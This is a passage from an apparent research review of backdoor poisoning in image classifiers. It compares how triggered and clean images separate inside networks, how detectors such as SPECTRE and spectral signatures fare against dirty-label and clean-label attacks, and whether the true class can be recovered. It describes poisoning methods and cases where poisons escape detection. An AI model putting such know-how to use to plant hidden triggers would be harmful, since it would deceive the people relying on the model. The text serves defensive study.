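Li and colleagues had already tested whether undoing the trigger's effect on activations restores the true class. In a ResNet-18 trained on CIFAR-10, they plotted the activations of one penultimate-layer neuron for the same images with and without a patch trigger. The two distributions clearly differed in the backdoored network. After their correction, the distributions nearly matched, and the network classified most triggered images correctly.

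They also proved a theorem for their two-class model, in which clean source inputs have mean −μ and triggered inputs have mean −μ + ε. The network has one hidden layer, where each neuron j computes w_j · x, subtracts a stored mean, divides by a stored standard deviation, and then rescales the result. If the trigger shifts the inputs without changing their spread, the full correction adds w_j · ε to the neuron's stored mean, which subtracts the trigger's average effect on that neuron.

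A parameter α measures how much of the alteration remains, from 1 (no correction) to 0 (full correction). The theorem holds when the network misclassifies less than half of each clean class, the attack works more than half the time, and triggered inputs vary no more than clean ones. Under these conditions, the probability that the network assigns a triggered input to its source class rises steadily as α falls.

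The theorem supports the correction but does not show that a residue exists. With only two classes, any input that leaves the target class receives the source label. Even if the trigger mapped all source inputs to nearly the same point, the correction could move that point to the clean source mean, and recovery would be nearly complete. Recovery after a fixed correction is evidence of a residue only when the network must distinguish among several source classes.

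The experiments met this condition. Li and colleagues reconstructed the trigger from the trained network and added it to a small set of clean images. They then adjusted the means and standard deviations stored in the network's normalisation layers until the activations of the triggered images matched those of the clean ones. This changed fewer than 10,000 numbers and none of the roughly 11 million trained weights. The table gives the share of triggered CIFAR-10 images that then received their true label.

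| Trigger | One target for all classes | A different target for each class |
|---|---|---|
| Patch | 88.4% | 88.4% |
| Faint chessboard pattern | 87.9% | 88.2% |
| Single pixel | 88.6% | 88.1% |
| Slight warp | 85.3% | 86.1% |
| Blended picture | 62.5% | Not tested |
| Wave of brightness | 33.6% | Not tested |

The first four rows are only weak evidence against the view that the labels decide the balance. Recovery was almost the same for both kinds of backdoor, even though only a backdoor with a different target for each class forces the network to use the true class. But the correction starts in the early layers, where the true class is present in both cases, so the late layers receive activations that have already been repaired. The results show that the network can still classify the image once something has undone the trigger's effect, much as Chen and colleagues' retrained networks could,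 but not how much of the true class would have reached the last layer without the correction.

Poisoning more images made little difference. For the chessboard pattern, the recovery rate was 88.5% with 50 poisoned images from each class and 86.6% with 250. It was still 85.0% for an attack designed to keep the internal distributions of clean and triggered images close.

The wave trigger is the most informative failure. After correction, the network assigned only 1.6% of the triggered images to the target class, but it classified just 33.6% correctly and gave nearly two-thirds some other wrong label. A correction can therefore stop the trigger from producing the target label without restoring the source-class features. The wave covers the whole image and may distort those features from the first layer onwards, or the correction may fit some classes badly.

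### How the balance changes with depth

The trigger can take effect quite suddenly as an image passes through the network. *Defending Against Backdoor Attacks by Layer-wise Feature Analysis (Extended Abstract)* (Jebreel, Domingo-Ferrer and Li, 2024) summarises the layer-wise study described earlier. It measures closeness to the target class by cosine similarity, which depends on the angle between two vectors and not on their lengths. In the second half of the network, clean images from the target class move towards that class's average first, and triggered images follow only once the trigger takes effect.

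Clean and triggered images therefore often differ most before the end of the network. With BadNets on traffic signs in MobileNetV2, both were about equally similar to the target-class average by the last layer before the classifier. In Jebreel and colleagues' tests on traffic signs, activation clustering caught 0.3% of BadNets images, while their own detector, which uses three layers around the point of greatest difference, caught 99.99%.

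Even so, the true class could still be represented in the last layer. Two vectors that each have a cosine similarity of 0.95 with the target average are about 18 degrees from it, but they can be as much as 36 degrees from each other. Ahlers and colleagues recovered the true class of 73.6% of signs with a BadNets trigger after the last block of their network. The two architectures differ, but the results are compatible. A triggered stop sign can come close to the speed-limit signs and still keep enough of its own features for its true class to be recovered.

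Jebreel and colleagues find the largest separation in the second half of the network, whereas Ahlers and colleagues often get the best recovery earlier. These results are compatible. Separation depends on how far triggered images are from clean target images, and this distance grows as the clean images gather around their average. Recovery depends on whether the trigger moves different images in a similar way and leaves their true class readable.

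In the penultimate layer, the average displacement may be close to the smallest one that works. *Robust Backdoor Removal by Reconstructing Trigger-Activated Changes in Latent Representation* computes the shortest vector s that moves every clean image in a reference set into the target class t. It minimises ½‖s‖² subject to

(w_t − w_c) · (R(x_i) + s) ≥ 0

for every image x_i and every other class c, where R(x_i) is the image's penultimate-layer representation and w_c is the final layer's weight vector for class c. In a ResNet-18 trained on CIFAR-10, s correlated strongly with the measured average displacement, neuron by neuron.

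If the trigger only added s, the differences between source classes would survive in full. The correlation cannot establish this, because it concerns only the average displacement. In the shrinking model, that average is t − m for every k, so the same s could match both a network that preserves the class differences and one that erases them.

### Recovery in vision transformers

A vision transformer divides an image into patches and represents each patch as a vector called a token. An additional class token collects information from the patches, and the classifier uses its final state. Researchers can therefore test which tokens retain information about the true class, as well as how deep in the network that information persists.

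Karayalçin and colleagues subtracted the average displacement either from the class token alone or from all tokens. They did this at one layer per model, chosen by how sharply the effects of adding and subtracting the displacement increased there. They also tried a more thorough correction, replacing each matrix W that writes to the tokens with

W − r rᵀ W,

where r is the trigger direction scaled to length 1. After this change, those matrices can no longer write anything along r. The table gives the average share of triggered images that received their true label.

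| Data set | Models | Clean accuracy | Class token only | All tokens | Direction removed from weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 12 | 95.4% | 22.8% | 70.6% | 84.6% |
| CIFAR-100 | 13 | 78.6% | 19.7% | 39.5% | 51.4% |
| Tiny ImageNet (200 classes) | 8 | 70.7% | 21.6% | 51.9% | 56.4% |

A recovery rate of about 20% is more impressive with 100 or 200 classes than with ten, because chance is then 1% or less. But the chosen layer was not necessarily late in the network. After Karayalçin and colleagues corrected the class token, later layers could still copy information about the true class from the patches, so these rates do not measure only what the class token had kept. Removing the direction from the weights has the same limitation, because it acts throughout the network.

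Karayalçin and colleagues' layer-by-layer results show when information about the trigger reaches the class token. In early layers, correcting that token alone did almost nothing, because the information was still in the patch tokens. The effect of the correction then increased sharply over two or three layers. This increase came earlier for faint triggers, such as a warp, than for fixed patterns, such as a patch trigger. They suggest that the network can detect a faint change in each image patch separately, whereas a fixed pattern looks different from one position to another.

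Recovery often kept rising in the layers after that. Karayalçin and colleagues warn that subtracting the vector so late might simply stop the model from ever choosing the target class. That would be a reason to doubt that the vector reverses the trigger accurately, but the activations would still have to contain information about the true class. Without that information, a model that can't choose the target would pick the true class no more often than chance.

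### A readable residue can be a small part of the gap

A linear probe could measure the source-class features that remain without relying on an average displacement. An experimenter would train a linear classifier to predict the true class from the penultimate-layer representations of triggered images, then test it on new triggered images. Failure despite plenty of training data would be better evidence of erasure than a low recovery rate, although a non-linear classifier might still succeed.

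Even a perfect probe would not show that the residue separates poisoned images from clean images with the same label. In the invented traffic-sign example, clean speed-limit signs are at (0, 10, 0), and those with a sticker are at (0, 11, 9). Suppose stop signs with a sticker are at (1, 11, 9), so the residue is (1, 0, 0). If signs with a sticker vary along the first coordinate with a normal distribution and a standard deviation of 0.2, a probe could distinguish the stop signs from the speed-limit signs with about 99% accuracy. But the residue accounts for only about 1% of the squared distance between the poisoned stop signs and the clean speed-limit signs, which is 1 + 1 + 81 = 83.

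To test whether the remaining source-class features matter for the gap between poisoned and clean images, an experimenter could find the directions that distinguish the source classes among triggered images, remove them from all representations, and check whether the two groups still separate. In this example they would, because the sticker coordinate alone keeps them nine units apart.

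## Whether the gap survives when the true class matches the label

If an attacker only adds a sticker to randomly chosen speed-limit signs and keeps their correct label, any gap between the poisoned and clean images is the trigger's effect, m_Q − m_T. If the gap disappears, source-class features probably produce much of it in dirty-label attacks. If it remains, a gap can occur without those features.

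Many researchers expect clean-label poisons to blend in with clean images. Abbasi and colleagues describe them as lying on or near the region that legitimate images of the class occupy, where simple spectral detectors miss them. They say dirty-label poisons are often the easiest kind to detect. *Circumventing Backdoor Defenses That Are Based on Latent Separability* (2022) suggests that this is because the strong trigger signal that pushes a dirty-label poison out of its true class also separates it from the clean images. A clean-label poison, such as a speed-limit sign labelled "speed limit", doesn't need to be pushed out of its true class.

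### Similar numbers of poisons, with correct and false labels

Yang and colleagues tested nine detectors on CIFAR-10 networks, with both kinds of poisoning. One, SPECTRE, estimates the mean and covariance of the clean images with a method that a small group of poisons cannot distort much. It then rescales the representations so that clean images vary equally in all directions, and looks for outliers. Yang and colleagues gave SPECTRE the target class and the number of poisons, so its results depend mainly on how well the poisons separate from the clean images.

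Four of the attacks are clean-label. LC, the label-consistent attack by Tsipras and colleagues, perturbs each image before adding the trigger. SIG, by Barni and colleagues, adds a wave of brightness to the image. BAAT changes an attribute of what the image shows, so its trigger differs between images. COMBAT uses a trigger generator that the attacker trains in alternation with a stand-in classifier.

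The table compares these attacks with three dirty-label attacks. It gives the share of poisoned images that each detector found, averaged over ten runs. "Missed" means the detector did not identify the poisoned class.

| Attack | Labels | Poisoned share of target label | SPECTRE | Tang and colleagues' test | SCR |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BadNets | False | 9% | 94.8% | Missed | 98.2% |
| Blended | False | 9% | 99.8% | 96.4% | 100% |
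| Bpp | False | 9% | 98.0% | Missed | 100% |
| LC | Correct | 10% | 100% | Missed | 100% |
| SIG | Correct | 10% | 99.8% | Missed | 100% |
| BAAT | Correct | 10% | 97.0% | Missed | 100% |
| COMBAT | Correct | 50% | 37.5% | 97.6% | 99.96% |

The first six attacks each alter 500 images. In a clean-label attack, these make up 10% of the 5,000 images in the target class. In a dirty-label attack, they are added to the 5,000 clean images and make up about 9% of the resulting 5,500. Poisoned images are therefore about equally rare under their label in both cases, and SPECTRE detected the clean-label ones at least as easily as the dirty-label ones.

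SIG is the clearest case, because the attacker adds only the wave. SPECTRE missed about one of the 500 poisons and flagged about one clean image. If both groups were normally distributed with equal spread along a single direction, these errors would put their means about 6.4 standard deviations apart. The same calculation gives about 4.2 for BadNets. These distances are rough, because SPECTRE's score is more complicated than a position along one line, but SIG's poisons were clearly distinguishable from the clean images.

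This is strong evidence that a trigger can produce a gap without another class's features, but weaker evidence that training amplified the trigger's effect. A wave covers the whole image, so it might shift the representation even in a network without the backdoor. Running the same images through a network trained on clean data would show how much of the gap came from training on poisoned data. Li and colleagues made this comparison for a patch and found little change in the clean network, but a wave alters far more pixels, so their result may not apply to it.

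The comparison also covers only successful attacks, which excludes LC, SIG and COMBAT on CIFAR-100 and Tiny ImageNet because they did not reach the required 80% success rate. The poisons in those cases may have blended in because the networks had barely learned the trigger. The common expectation may hold for many attempted clean-label attacks, though not for the successful ones tested here.

The detection rate also depends on the detector. Beatrix, which detects unusual relationships between activations, caught 62.4% of the BadNets poisons but 99.4% of SIG's. PSBD, which switches off random parts of the network and measures how its predictions shift, detected all the BadNets poisons but only 2.6% of SIG's and 0.2% of BAAT's.

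PSBD found 95.8% of the LC poisons. LC images, unlike SIG images, contain features that conflict with their label, so PSBD might be responding to that conflict. But PSBD missed most of the poisons in three dirty-label attacks on CIFAR-100, so conflict cannot be the whole explanation.

### When half the class carries the trigger

SPECTRE caught 37.5% of COMBAT's poisons, which is worse than chance and suggests that they did not simply blend in with the clean images. COMBAT poisoned 2,500 of the 5,000 target images. SPECTRE's error rates on the other attacks imply that it flagged as many images as there were poisons. Picking 2,500 images at random would have caught about half of the poisons, or 1,250. SPECTRE caught 938, so the other 1,562 images it flagged were clean.

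Yang and colleagues report a false-alarm rate of 32.9% for this attack. The decimal point is probably misplaced, since 1,562 false alarms among the data set's 47,500 clean images is a rate of 3.29%.

A result so far below chance means that SPECTRE could partly distinguish the groups but rated the clean images as more unusual than the poisoned ones. The same happened with BAAT. SPECTRE found all of the poisons on CIFAR-100, where they made up 10% of the target class, and 40.4% of them on Tiny ImageNet, where they made up half.

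Dirty-label poisons can cause the same reversal. On Tiny ImageNet, the target class contained 1,000 BadNets poisons and about 500 clean images. SPECTRE flagged 508 of the poisons and about 492 of the clean images, nearly all of them. It separated the two groups almost perfectly but treated the smaller, clean group as the poison.

Clean-label attackers often have to poison a larger share of the examples with a given label than dirty-label attackers do. That larger share can make a detector fail even when the gap remains, so a comparison of the two kinds of poisoning has to hold the share fixed.

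Tang and colleagues' test does not require poisons to be a minority, and it detected 97.6% of COMBAT's poisons with no false alarms. For a given gap, the evidence for poisoning grows with n p(1 − p), a factor in the test's formula. This factor is 1,250 for COMBAT, 450 for the other clean-label attacks and about 455 for BadNets, which may be why the test identified COMBAT but missed LC, SIG and BAAT. The test also missed BadNets and Bpp, whose poisons are mislabelled, so the failures need not be due to correct labels.

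### What remains after subtracting clean images

SCR subtracts from each image's representation h the closest weighted average of clean images with the same label. This leaves the residual

r = h − Σ α_j h_j,

where h_j are the representations of 30 trusted clean images, and the weights α_j are not negative and add up to 1. The method then scores each image by how far its residual extends in the direction that many residuals under the label share.

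In the invented traffic-sign example, suppose the clean speed-limit signs range from (0, 7, 0) to (0, 13, 0). A speed-limit sign with a sticker is at (0, 11, 9). The closest clean average is (0, 11, 0), so the residual is (0, 0, 9), which contains only the sticker's effect.

A poisoned stop sign at (6, 3, 9) is closest to the clean average at (0, 7, 0), which leaves a residual of (6, −4, 9). This residual combines stop-sign features, a shortage of speed-limit features and the sticker's effect, which accounts for 61% of the squared length. SCR would flag both signs, but only the clean-label sign's residual isolates the trigger.

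The residuals' directions matter more for detection than their lengths. When Yang and colleagues scored images by residual length alone, the average detection rate on CIFAR-10 fell from 99.7% to 70.2%. This is consistent with the trigger shifting the poisons' residuals in a common direction. But if dirty-label poisons come from nine classes, they all lack features of the tenth, and this also shifts their residuals in a common direction.

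Visible overlap in a plot is weak evidence that poisoned and clean images blend. When BAAT's poisons are plotted with clean images along the two directions of greatest variation, the two groups overlap before SCR's subtraction and separate more clearly afterwards. But SPECTRE found 97.0% of these poisons without the subtraction, so the groups were already separate in the full representation space. Most of that separation was not visible in the two-dimensional plot.

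### Correct labels with another class's features

LC is a less pure test of the trigger than SIG, because Tsipras and colleagues also altered the underlying images. If m_A is the mean representation of the altered images before the trigger is present, the gap is

m_P − m_T = (m_A − m_T) + (m_P − m_A).

The first term is the effect of the alteration, which can include another class's features, and the second is the effect of the trigger. SPECTRE's perfect score for LC applies to the sum of the two effects.

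The training losses suggest that the first term is substantial. Tsipras and colleagues measured the loss on poisoned images with and without the trigger. The loss was similar to that on clean images, and often much lower, when the trigger was present, but it stayed high throughout training when the trigger was removed. The network therefore relied heavily on the trigger to label the altered images correctly and did not learn to recognise them from their ordinary features. A person would say these images belong to the target class, but the network has to overcome conflicting features much as it does with a dirty-label poison.

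Tsipras and colleagues' comparison of two ways to alter the poisoned images supports this account. Adversarial perturbations, which add features of an incorrect class, produced stronger backdoors than blending images with a generative model. They suggest that the blended images are blurry and have few clear features of any class. A model can therefore classify such an image in training by learning only a weak link to the trigger, which won't override the clear features of a test image from another class.

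Adding a little random noise to images before applying the trigger usually strengthened the backdoor, but adding a lot weakened it. Heavy noise should have worked well if making images harder to classify were enough to strengthen a trigger. Learning the trigger alongside competing features apparently helps too.

SIG adds only the wave, yet it still produced a working backdoor and a clear gap. A gap can therefore form without such competition between classes, though the competition may strengthen the trigger's signal.

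### Poisons that imitate triggered images of another class

In *Hidden Trigger Backdoor Attacks*, Saha, Subramanya and Pirsiavash (2020) designed poisons that look like ordinary, correctly labeled images of the target class but have internal features resembling those of source-class images with the trigger. The trigger never appears in the training images. Any gap would therefore come from these imitated features, which could reflect the source class, the trigger or both.

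Saha and colleagues tested ten pairs of ImageNet classes, with 100 poisons and 800 clean images under each target label. Spectral signatures, the detector by Tran and colleagues, flagged 135 images per pair. It found none of the poisons in eight pairs, and 55 and 8 in the other two. Saha and colleagues attribute the failures to weak separation between the poisons and the clean images, which they also observed in a two-dimensional plot.

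Random selection would have found about 15 poisons per pair, but the detector found none in eight pairs. This suggests that the poisons were unusually close to the label's mean along the direction the detector used. A detector that looks for images unusually close to the mean might have found some of them.

This experiment also removes the process that Tran and colleagues consider responsible for the gap. In the main set-up, Saha and colleagues trained only the last layer, so each image had the same penultimate-layer representation before and after poisoning, and training could not amplify anything in it. The result shows that a backdoor can work without a gap that this detector can find, but not what happens when the whole network is trained.

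*Poisoning-based Backdoor Attacks for Arbitrary Target Label with Positive Triggers* (2024) reports that spectral signatures also failed against its clean-label poisons, which had no outlying scores on any of four image data sets. This suggests that a clean-label attack can succeed without leaving an obvious outlier group. But as with the hidden-trigger attack, the detector uses only one direction in the representation space, so it could miss a gap along another.

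Other correctly labelled poisons do stand out because they carry features of another class. In a feature-collision attack, the attacker alters an image so that its representation resembles that of an image from another class. *An Overview of Backdoor Attacks Against Deep Neural Networks and Possible Defences* describes a detector that compares each training image's label with the labels of its nearest neighbours in the representation space. On CIFAR-10, the detector found all the poisons from feature-collision attacks and kept more than 95% of the clean images.

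These attacks usually aim at particular test images and need no trigger. Another class's features can therefore also produce a gap on their own.

### The label signal and the trigger signal

A different kind of evidence comes from the network's output. Xu, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *CLIP-Guided Backdoor Defense through Entropy-Based Poisoned Dataset Separation*, used two models to look for poisons. One is CLIP, which learned from pictures and captions and can classify images without training on the suspect data. The other is the possibly backdoored network after five passes through that data. For each image x with recorded label y, they compute

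−log p(y | x)

under both models, where p is the probability that the model gives the recorded label.

A dirty-label poison tends to get a high value from CLIP because its picture doesn't match its label. It often gets a low value from the backdoored network, which has learned to predict the label from the trigger. In a clean-label poison, the picture matches the label, so CLIP's value is a much weaker clue. The backdoored network's value is still unusually low. Xu and colleagues observed this with LC, SIG and CTRL, another clean-label attack.

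Results on the house-number data set SVHN partly separate the two signals. CLIP identified only 13.4% of the digits correctly, hardly better than the 10% expected from guessing, so it could provide little information about false labels. The defence still reduced CTRL's success rate to 8.6% and that of a dirty-label blended trigger to 0.1%. Xu and colleagues attribute these reductions to the backdoored network's low loss. But the defence failed completely against the dirty-label attack Bpp, so the trigger signal is not always enough.

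Each value that Xu and colleagues call entropy is the loss on one recorded label, not the spread of the model's predictions over all labels. These values also don't measure distance in the representation space. In the traffic-sign example, the "speed limit" score is the second coordinate plus half the third. A speed-limit sign with a sticker, represented at (0, 11, 9), scores 15.5. A clean sign with very strong speed-limit features, represented at (0, 15.5, 0), gets the same score. Both have the same low loss, although their representations are about 10 units apart.

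The lower loss means that clean-label poisons differ from typical clean images in some way that affects the output, but it does not show whether they form a separate group or resemble the most easily recognised members of their class. The clean-label attacks in these experiments poisoned half of the target class, so the results are not directly comparable with SPECTRE's results for LC and SIG at 10%.

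### Recovering the true class after clean-label training

The attacked test images still come from other classes, and their source-class features may remain in the representations of a network that learned the backdoor only from speed-limit signs.

Clean-label training plausibly leaves more source-class features in the representation than dirty-label training does. With SIG, the network never trains on a stop sign with the wave and the label "speed limit", so the loss does not directly train it to suppress stop-sign features when the wave is present. At test time, the trigger has to outweigh those features. With LC, the trigger appears in training alongside features of other classes, and the network lowers its loss by discounting them. LC might therefore leave less of the source class than SIG.

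Source-recovery experiments could test this prediction, but none of the seven attacks in the layer-by-layer study by Ahlers and colleagues is a clean-label attack. Li and colleagues found a low recovery rate for a wave trigger, but this may be because the wave distorts the image, not because of the labels. A fair test would use the same trigger with both correct and incorrect labels.

The hidden-trigger experiment provides an indirect answer for networks with fixed features. When Saha and colleagues trained the last layer on clean data, the network correctly classified 98.7% of source-class test images with the trigger. When they trained it on poisoned data, accuracy on these images fell to 43.7%. Only the last layer differed, so the representations were identical. Replacing the poisoned last layer with the clean one would therefore correct the classification of nearly all these images.

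With only two classes, the patch could have pushed every image towards the source class. This is unlikely because the patch covered less than 2% of the picture and the clean last layer had never trained on it. Testing triggered images of the target class would show whether it did.

The source class can thus remain fully readable while a backdoor changes the answer, but the fixed layers made this outcome much easier. In a related test, Saha and colleagues built the poisons from features of an earlier layer. The model still classified 50.4% of triggered source images correctly when only the last layer was trainable, and 64.6% when the last three were. The attack was weaker when training could change the representations, but accuracy alone does not show what happened to the source-class features.

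### Why a sufficient trigger does not fix the proportions

SIG's poisoned images show a clear gap even though their true class matches the label, so coming from another class cannot be the only reason poisoned images separate. The source class may still contribute substantially in dirty-label attacks, where the poisoned images also come from another class.

Detection rates are a poor measure of how much the sticker and the source-class residue each contribute to the gap, because the rates stop rising once the groups are far enough apart. In the traffic-sign example, the sticker moves clean speed-limit signs by (0, 1, 9), and the full gap for poisoned stop signs is (6, −7, 9). The standard deviations along the three coordinates are 3, 3 and 1, so these distances are about 9.0 and 9.5 standard deviations. A good detector would find almost every poisoned input in both cases. Yet the source-class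 residue, (6, −8, 0), has a length of 10 in unscaled units, compared with 9.1 for the sticker's effect.

Subtracting a clean-label gap from a dirty-label gap would not work either, because the two networks learn different representations and may learn the trigger to different degrees. Using the same trigger in both would help, but a patch that works well with false labels often fails with correct ones, as in the plain clean-label test by Tsipras and colleagues. A small gap in such a network could mean only that the network learned the trigger poorly.

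Granziol's detailed measurements don't include the distance between triggered images from the two classes, so they don't establish how much of the gap comes from the source class. Measuring that share requires comparing clean and triggered images from both classes in the dirty-label network itself.
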